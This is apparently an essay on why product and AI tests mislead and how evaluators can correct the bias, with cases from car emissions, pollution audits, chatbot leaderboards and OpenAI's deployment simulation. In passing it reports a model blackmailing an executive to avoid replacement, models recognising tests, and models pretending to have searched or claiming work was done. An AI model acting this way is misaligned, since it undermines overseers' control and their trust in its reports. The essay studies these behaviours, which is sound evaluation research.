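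Carmakers have a lot of money at stake. LeRaffl explains that a manufacturer whose new cars exceed its average CO2 target pays €95 per excess gram for every car it registers that year, so missing the target by one gram costs €95 million on a million cars. Germany's car industry association welcomed the delay.

The Commission argues that the delay gives manufacturers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids, and that the 80 km threshold rewards longer electric ranges. Manufacturers also can't make owners plug their cars in. But the usual innocent reasons for an unrealistic test don't apply here, because the meters have already measured the real emissions of hundreds of thousands of plug-in hybrids, and the correction changes one number in a formula. The remaining disagreement is about who should bear the cost of an accurate figure, and when.

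### When the factory hires its own auditor

A company can also influence a test through the person who carries it out. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured this effect in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

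The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with these rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, which the researchers called back-checks.
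- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the engineers back-checked a sample of those plants too, without telling the auditors that they might. The table shows how many readings for particulate matter, mostly soot and dust from boiler chimneys, fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

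| Plants | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an auditor assigned | 39% | 14% |

At the plants that hired their own auditors, only 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the back-checks.

Advance notice doesn't seem to fully explain why the auditors reported so few breaches. Plants knew when the auditor would come but not when the engineers would, so some may have run their pollution controls harder on the day of the audit. But assigned auditors also arranged their visits in advance, and they reported far more breaches. The engineers' back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. This suggests that some auditors invented unremarkable readings just inside the limit, because an auditor who measured a very clean plant would have no reason to make it look dirtier.

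Across all the pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. A change in who did the auditing can't explain the result, because auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants they had been assigned. The plants also polluted less afterwards, and the dirtiest ones improved the most. Some false reporting continued, since 39% is still well above 14%.

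Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much random assignment, central payment, back-checks or bonuses each contributed. They expect the parts to depend on one another. Without checks, for example, auditors could take higher pay without doing better audits, and a plant that picks its auditor can reward leniency even if someone checks the readings.

For AI, the experiment is best read as evidence that payment can distort a test, not as a measure of how much. The Gujarat auditors seem to have made up readings, whereas an AI evaluator who wants to please a client could report every number truthfully but agree to test only short conversations. A back-check that repeated the same test would turn up no errors.

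### Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard

The best-documented case in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The votes produce a chess-style rating for each model, and companies advertise where their models rank.

In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which reported that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and choose which to make public. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies, so they had an interest too.

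Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. If the company publishes only that rating, readers can't tell that it is inflated.

LMArena replied that its policy on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use the option, and that it listed scores only for models available to the public. It kept collecting votes after a model's release, and it disputed the paper's simulations of how much private testing helps. The point about new votes is a good one, because if the listed rating comes mostly from votes cast after release, most of the 20 points gained by luck disappear.

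However, new votes don't remove the effect of tuning. If the 27 versions differ in style, the company learns from private testing which style Arena visitors prefer, and the version it chooses will keep winning votes there. That version may not be better at other work, such as accounting. Singh and colleagues trained a model with different amounts of Arena data. With the largest amount, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard differs from the leaderboard because a language model judges the answers. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but not how many leaderboard places a company could gain.

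When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating that put the model second on the LMArena leaderboard. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, and the version people could download later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy wasn't what it expected from developers, and it changed the policy. The votes were real and the test conditions were the same for every model, but most people who read the score would never use the version that received it.

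The leaderboard began as an academic project. It became a company in 2025, raised $100 million from investors and started selling evaluations, including to AI developers. The company now depends on some of the developers it ranks, though that doesn't show that its rankings favour them.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

The developer usually decides which outsiders can test a model's safety before release, for how long and with what access. Signatories to the EU's code of practice are expected to use independent external evaluators in many cases, but they appoint those evaluators themselves, much as industrial plants in Gujarat picked their own environmental auditors.

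Some AI evaluators work under contract to the developers. The UK AI Security Institute is funded by the government, and METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Evaluators that developers don't pay still need their permission to see the next model, which gives them some reason to stay on good terms. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of paid and unpaid evaluators on the same model, so the size of any effect of payment is unknown.

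When evaluators have only a short time with a model, they may not draw out its full abilities, which makes a test of dangerous capabilities easier to pass even if no one distorts the result. In its April 2025 report on OpenAI's o3, METR noted that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple agent software, and it thought more effort would have brought out better performance.

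OpenAI both funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and chose the conditions under which it tested its own model. The research group Epoch AI built the benchmark, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. The public learned of the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of more than 25%. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI may have allowed more computing or used better surrounding software, the question sets differed somewhat, and the released o3 wasn't the same model as the one announced. Any of these could explain the gap without cheating. But people who used o3 got the released model under ordinary limits, so the 25% score didn't measure the performance available to them.

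Outside researchers can also test a model without an invitation, but they can lose their accounts for doing it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, pointed out that companies' terms of use often forbid the kind of probing that safety research requires. The paper asked companies to promise not to punish research done in good faith.

Production traffic is even harder to get, so outsiders can't work out how far a test's mix of conditions is from that of real use. Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations but a weaker one for withholding counts. Fuel meters in European cars report how much fuel a car has used and how far it has gone without revealing where. A chatbot company could publish the share of conversations that run past 50 messages. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released statistics on what people use their chatbots for,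 so they can evidently produce such counts.

### Where the incentive account struggles

Companies' interests don't seem to be the main reason for easy tests, since tests by people with nothing to sell are mostly no more realistic. Academics write many of the published safety benchmarks, yet most of those that Yu and colleagues surveyed test only one reply, and none that Li and colleagues reviewed systematically measures the effect of long sessions.

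Academics arguably have the opposite interest. They have a reason to make models fail, because a benchmark that every model passes attracts little attention. They still chose short conversations and cooperative simulated users, presumably because these are cheap, easy to repeat and familiar from earlier benchmarks. They also want other people to adopt their work, which favours a test that runs overnight on one computer, but they would want that convenience even if no company cared about the scores.

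Developers also publish findings that make their own models look bad. OpenAI, for example, admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, stress-tested models working as agents for invented companies. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

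Anthropic may have had little to lose by publishing its bad result. It tested 16 models from several developers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also reached 96%, so customers may have had little reason to switch. The company may even have gained a reputation for honesty. But if the incentive account treats both hiding a bad result and publishing one as self-interest, nothing a company does could count as evidence against it.

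A narrower version of this claim is easier to test. Flattering conditions should be most common where a test result has consequences for the company, such as a fine, a refusal or a lost place in a ranking. The plug-in hybrids, the Gujarat readings and the Arena scores all fit. Anthropic's blackmail rate also fits, since no law or ranking depended on it and the test conditions weren't flattering. The US braking standard fits less well, because a car that fails it can't legally be sold, yet the standard includes tests in near-total darkness. But the regulator wrote those conditions. On this narrower view, developers would make blackmail scenarios easier if governments began to fine them for high blackmail rates and left them to design the tests.

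## How to detect and correct the bias

An evaluator who knows that a test was too easy can sometimes correct the score without running the test again. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. List the conditions of real use that could change how well the system works.
2. Estimate how common each condition is, preferably from logs.
3. Test the system in each condition, and report the success rate and the number of cases for each one separately.
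4. Weight the success rates by the real shares to forecast performance in use.
5. After release, measure the same thing in the same way and compare it with the forecast.

The list of conditions in step 1 has to balance detail against sample size. Treating "rain" as one condition hides the difference between drizzle and a downpour, but if the evaluator splits rain into 20 kinds, most kinds will have too few test cases for a reliable estimate. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, choose conditions to fit the question the evaluation has to answer, instead of combining every label in the data.

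Logs help with step 2 only if the software can detect the condition. A chatbot company can count the conversations that run past 50 messages, but it can't count the users who misread the last message. A new product has no logs, so its maker has to use logs from an older product or a small trial, and people may use the new product differently.

### Reweighting

The forecast in step 4 is the overall success rate from the start of the report, with the test's success rates and the real shares:

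forecast = the sum, over all conditions, of (deployment share) × (success rate in the test)

An evaluator can get the same answer by weighting each test case by its condition's share of real use divided by that condition's share of the test set. Suppose 100 of the invented driving system's 1,000 test cases were in poor conditions, which make up 30% of real use. Each poor-condition case then counts three times and each clear-condition case about 0.78 times, which lowers the score from 96.2% to the correct 92.6%.

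The correction makes the result less precise because it relies heavily on those 100 cases. The margin of error is about 2.4 points either way, compared with 1.5 for a test of the same size with the real mix of conditions. An evaluator who plans to reweight can reduce the margin to about 1.4 points by *oversampling* the poor conditions, using 550 poor cases and 450 clear ones. A test can therefore concentrate on hard conditions and still give an unbiased estimate of performance in use, as long as the evaluator knows how common each condition is in real use.

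Expert grading is often the main expense. Zhang and colleagues reduce it by having a cheap grader, such as a language model, mark every answer, while experts mark a random sample. Comparing the two sets of marks on that sample shows how far off the cheap grader is, so its bias can be kept out of the result. On eight benchmarks, the method estimated the success rate within each condition about as precisely as expert grading alone would with 2.7 to 11 times as many expert marks. They also derive a version for deployment-weighted scores but didn't test it.

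Yu and colleagues apply reweighting to a refusal test. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of the benchmark's requests about self-harm and 4.9% of the hateful ones. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, such requests make up about 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. Multiplying each failure rate by the share of queries gives roughly one failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hate. (The table's results for violent and sexual content match this calculation only if their two prevalence figures are swapped.) The calculation assumes that the benchmark's requests about self-harm are as hard to refuse as real ones, which reweighting between categories cannot check.

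Sometimes the weights matter more than the test results. Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health agency could use that figure to decide where to look first, but it would mislead a parent who wanted to know which model was safer.

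Reweighting corrects only the mix of conditions. The forecast will still be wrong if the rain in the test was lighter than the rain in real use, or if the model behaved better because it recognised the test.

### When nobody tested a condition

If a condition has no test cases, it has no results to weight. Suppose that the missing condition makes up 5% of real use and that the system succeeds 93% of the time in the rest. The overall success rate is then between 88.35% (0.95 × 93%), if the system always fails in the missing condition, and 93.35%, if it always succeeds there. Testing more cases in the other conditions won't narrow this range, because its width of 5 points equals the missing condition's share of real use.

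Statisticians call these worst-case bounds. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them in 1953 on surveys with missing answers, then dropped them because they were often too wide to be useful. A five-point range may be tolerable for a shop's customer-service agent, but the bounds are useless for rare and serious failures. If a system fails in 0.1% of cases in the tested 95% of use, its overall failure rate could be anything from 0.095% to 5.095%, a 54-fold range.

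An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that similar conditions give similar results. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) presents a method based on this assumption, in which the range narrows as the untested cases get closer to the tested ones. If the assumption is very weak, the range widens back to the worst case. Suppose the missing 5% is heavy rain, and the system succeeds 80% of the time in moderate rain. If an engineer assumes that heavy rain lowers that rate by 0 to 20 points, overall success is between 91.35% and 92.35%.

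That range is only as reliable as the engineer's assumption, and similar conditions don't always give similar results. In the night tests described earlier, the Mazda slowed for a dummy in a reflective jacket but not for one in reflective strips. Few people would have treated those outfits as different conditions beforehand.

It is usually better to run a small test in the missing condition. Suppose that condition is heavy rain, which makes up 5% of use. Without any heavy-rain results, the overall success rate could fall anywhere in a five-point range. Fifty heavy-rain cases with an 80% success rate would leave a margin of about 11 points either way for heavy rain, which adds only about half a point either way to the uncertainty in the overall rate.

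### Does an easy test at least pick the better system?

A buyer choosing between two systems may not care about the exact success rates if the easy test ranks the systems correctly. Easy tests often do, at least for image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models on images like those they had learned from and on images from a different source.

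The table shows how well a model's accuracy on familiar images predicted its accuracy on the new ones. R² would be 1 if the prediction were perfect and 0 if it were useless. (The fits use a scale that stretches out scores close to 0% and 100%.)

| Familiar images | New images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | A fresh set collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| The same photographs | The same, with artificial fog | 0.990 |
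| Satellite pictures, 2002 to 2013 | Pictures from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Photographs from wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places | 0.881 or 0.536 |

Accuracy could fall a good deal on the new images, but models that did better on the familiar images nearly always did better on the new ones too. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, the models lie close to a line, hence "accuracy on the line". An evaluator who has tested enough models in both settings can draw that line and use it to predict another model's accuracy in the hard setting from its accuracy in the easy one. The weaker figure for wildlife cameras is for models trained from scratch, and the stronger one is for models pretrained on another large set of photographs.

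The pattern did not hold for spotting tumours in slides of breast tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored between 50%, which is guessing, and 95% on slides from a hospital they had never seen. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. The spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each kind of model over ten training runs, so a new hospital couldn't have used scores from familiar hospitals to choose among those models.

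Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, think the line reflects the tests more than the models. Their concern is spurious correlations, shortcuts that work in the training data and fail elsewhere. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a model was supposed to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, but many of the patients with one already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score higher on such a test than one that relies on the lung, but do worse in an emergency department, where patients don't have a tube yet.

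Salaudeen and colleagues worked out mathematically which changes in conditions expose a model's reliance on a shortcut. Under those changes, the strong positive correlation across models between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data disappears. They then audited the leading datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data and found that most still show the correlation. They argue that shortcuts therefore still work in most of these datasets, so a good result there is no evidence that a model can do without them.

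The claim that a dataset showing the line is a bad test applies only to datasets that people use to check for shortcuts. If it applied to every dataset, it would be circular, because no dataset could ever show that shortcuts are harmless. Miller and colleagues' finding can therefore be true of fog and new satellite pictures while Salaudeen and colleagues are right about chest tubes. A buyer needs to know whether real use will remove a cue that some of the systems depend on, and the line can't show this.

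An average can also hide the problem. In the follow-up *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the unfamiliar test images for groups where the pattern reverses and models with higher accuracy on familiar images do worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of a test set. Because the method deliberately looks for such groups, it shows that they exist but not how often a particular user would encounter them.

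Language models' ranking seems to stay the same when the task does. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions and found that most models' scores fell but their ranking stayed mostly the same. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, which changed the scores of 15 models without changing their order.

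*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied which questions went into a benchmark and found that the average model's accuracy moved over a range of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, enough to reverse some comparisons and change which model looked like the best choice. Rankings can be of little use when the task itself changes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places in the ranking between a test of common sense and the practical tasks it might be expected to predict.

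An easy test ranks systems fairly well if real conditions make the job harder for all of them in the same way. It ranks them poorly if they rely on different things, as the radar-only Volkswagen Taos and the other cars did in the dark. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs the failure rate, which a ranking doesn't give.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's attempt to build a test whose mix of conditions matches real use from the start. The method uses past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave.

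OpenAI first removes identifying information from recent ChatGPT conversations. It then picks users' messages at random and deletes everything after each one. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and another language model, with fixed instructions, counts the known kinds. The resulting rates are the forecast for real use. Once the new model is in use, OpenAI runs the same counts on the model's real conversations to check the forecast.

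The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models from between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, lying about the use of tools, and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done. The sample covers only part of real use, because it leaves out business customers, programming tools, conversations with attached files, and anybody who didn't let OpenAI use their data.

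A forecast is most useful when a behaviour is about to become much more or less common. OpenAI compared the simulation with its "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, all types of forbidden content. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall, across three model releases.

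| Categories compared | Deployment Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

OpenAI emphasises the top row, but nobody can tell before a release which rates will change by that much, so the bottom row is closer to what a developer would experience. The Challenging Prompts column has six mistakes in the top row, but three of them come from a single category, extremism. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the hard prompts in that category, so those prompts couldn't have predicted a change in either direction, which is a real weakness of the hard prompts.

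The simulation also forecast the rates themselves fairly well. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of this size means a forecast of either 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

Models also had trouble telling the simulation from real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of those from ordinary evaluations. Reusing real conversations seems to work better than disguising artificial ones. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, but the share that a detector classed as real-looking rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%.

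### Where the simulation failed

OpenAI registered its hypotheses for GPT-5.4 in advance. The main one was that the simulation would forecast rates better than simply assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but not significantly better overall (p = 0.66), so the hypothesis failed.

The simulation beat a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But that comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one of those categories. In the other nine categories, the simulation won only three times. A developer who used it for all 20 would have replaced some good forecasts with worse ones.

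The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a fall from the previous model's rate of 11.0, when the rate actually rose. OpenAI traced most of the error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, and has since changed the part of the system it mainly suspects. If the simulation had reproduced the real setting perfectly, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

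(OpenAI did find that the automated audit would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, came out. This was the only new misbehaviour in the period, so it's not much of a test of the audit.)

The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence a little. OpenAI registered a set before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, when the model was already in use but the team hadn't yet looked at the results. After seeing the results, OpenAI also corrected an error that had made the Challenging Prompts look worse than they were. The simulation's advantage over them in forecasting GPT-5.4's rates was still statistically significant, but only barely (p = 0.047), and OpenAI doesn't treat it as confirmed.

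A more basic limit is that the method can miss rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. The conversations also come from users of the old model, who may not have asked for things that only the new model can do.

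Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions have effects. When OpenAI replays a past session with an unreleased model, it can't let the model actually delete a user's files, so another language model simulates the computer's responses. Using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, OpenAI gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past responses, and read-only access to some live services. When GPT-5.4 was asked to pick the real session, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time if the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% if it had all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The result is impressive, but a difference that GPT-5.4 can't detect might still affect another model.

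### Using public conversations instead

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private conversations can replay WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. OpenAI repeated its study with 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

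In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of the forecasts for five OpenAI models were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Because the rates cover four orders of magnitude, this is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the last. The errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. This is not surprising, because the chats are old and mostly short, and about two-thirds have no more than two messages from the user.

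Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but this isn't the main obstacle. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the effect was much larger for some behaviours, such as concealing uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This agreement may mean that ordinary chats reveal something general about a model's safety. Sheahan and Carroll also raise the possibility that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults too. An OpenAI model did the judging, and it may have scored other OpenAI models more leniently.

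### What the other remedies cost and miss

Most companies don't have millions of conversations to replay, and a carmaker can't replay a crash. The table lists five other remedies.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users checked against people | Paying people to repeat some tasks | Users unlike the people hired |
| Random or unannounced conditions | More test runs | Anything outside the range of conditions drawn |
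| Stress tests with a safety margin | Some good systems fail | Dangers nobody thought of |
| Claims limited to tested conditions | A smaller market | Users who ignore the limits |
| Monitoring in service | Collecting data, and harm before anyone reacts | Failures that nobody records |

Evaluators can use a check against people to correct a simulated user's score, as well as to approve or reject the simulated user. Suppose an agent succeeds with the simulated user on 78% of 1,000 tasks. People then repeat a random 100 of those tasks, and the agent succeeds on 66% with people and 80% with the simulated user. Subtracting the 14-point difference from 78% gives a corrected score of 64%. Zhang and colleagues use the same method with cheap graders. It saves money only if the simulated user and real people tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which they did not in the Oxford medical trial.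 If the people are all young Americans, the corrected score estimates the agent's success rate with young Americans, not with users in general.

Random conditions make it harder to tune a system to the test, as with the US braking rule that lets testers choose any speed in a range. To keep the comparison fair, evaluators can draw the conditions once, use them for every system and publish them afterwards. Unannounced checks, like those on the Gujarat auditors, guard against a company preparing specially for the tester. Evaluators can check a chatbot this way by testing it through an ordinary customer's account, which would have caught the difference between the Llama 4 that Meta entered on the leaderboard and the one people could download. Neither random conditions nor unannounced checks help if all the conditions in the draw are easy.

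Engineers often build a bridge to carry several times its expected load. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar *safety margin* for AI, in which evaluators treat a benchmark's failure rate as the minimum for real use and multiply it to allow for what the test left out. But a test's failure rate isn't always a minimum. OpenAI's agents failed more often in tests than in real use, so a margin would have increased the overestimate.

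The size of the margin is also hard to justify without a record of past errors. OpenAI now has a short record from its 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. Doubling each forecast would have put it above the real rate in 15 categories. Multiplying by four would have done so in 19, and the remaining category, calculator hacking, would have needed a factor of 21. A developer can use such a record to choose a margin, though one model release is very little evidence.

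The easiest remedy is to limit the claim, since this needs no new tests. A carmaker that has tested its self-driving system only in dry weather can say so. Only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed specify which risks they leave out. Their checklist for benchmark designers starts with specifying these risks, and also includes reporting the exact model version and settings, justifying any severity scale, and drawing prompts from real use. They rate each item as low, medium or high effort, and linking failure rates to real exposure is one of the high-effort items. A limited claim protects people much better when the system can enforce it, for instance by disabling self-driving in fog, than when it only appears in a manual.

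Monitoring real use covers conditions that nobody thought to list, but a count of failures means little without knowing how many chances the system had to fail. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a finding that driverless Waymo cars had a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Few other operators provide the mileage needed for such a comparison, so the paper compares the types of crash instead, after reweighting a national sample of human crashes to resemble the places where automated cars drive. This can show that an unusual share of a fleet's crashes are of one kind, but not whether the fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

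*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* points out that even after accounting for mileage, a comparison is valid only if both groups drove on similar roads in similar conditions. For example, a self-driving fleet that doesn't operate in snow should be compared with people driving on days without snow.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of these remedies for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Developers will have to use test data that are sufficiently representative and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. They must state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also monitor the system once it is in use and report serious incidents.

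In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. These testing duties don't apply to cars, which the Act leaves almost entirely to vehicle law, or to ordinary customer-service chatbots, which aren't high-risk.

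The Act requires limited claims, monitoring, and something close to a representative test. It doesn't require developers to publish a score weighted by real use or a separate result for every condition. Testing in real-world conditions and checking a simulated user against people are both optional.

Different rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act considers a "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to track and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

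Developers that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice commit to tests whose results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, and to the serious elicitation described earlier. They also agree to monitor their models after release and to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, and the code lists the accuracy of similar past assessments as an example of what to consider. A developer can judge that accuracy properly only if it has recorded its forecasts and checked them later, but the code doesn't call for publishing the forecasts or the results.
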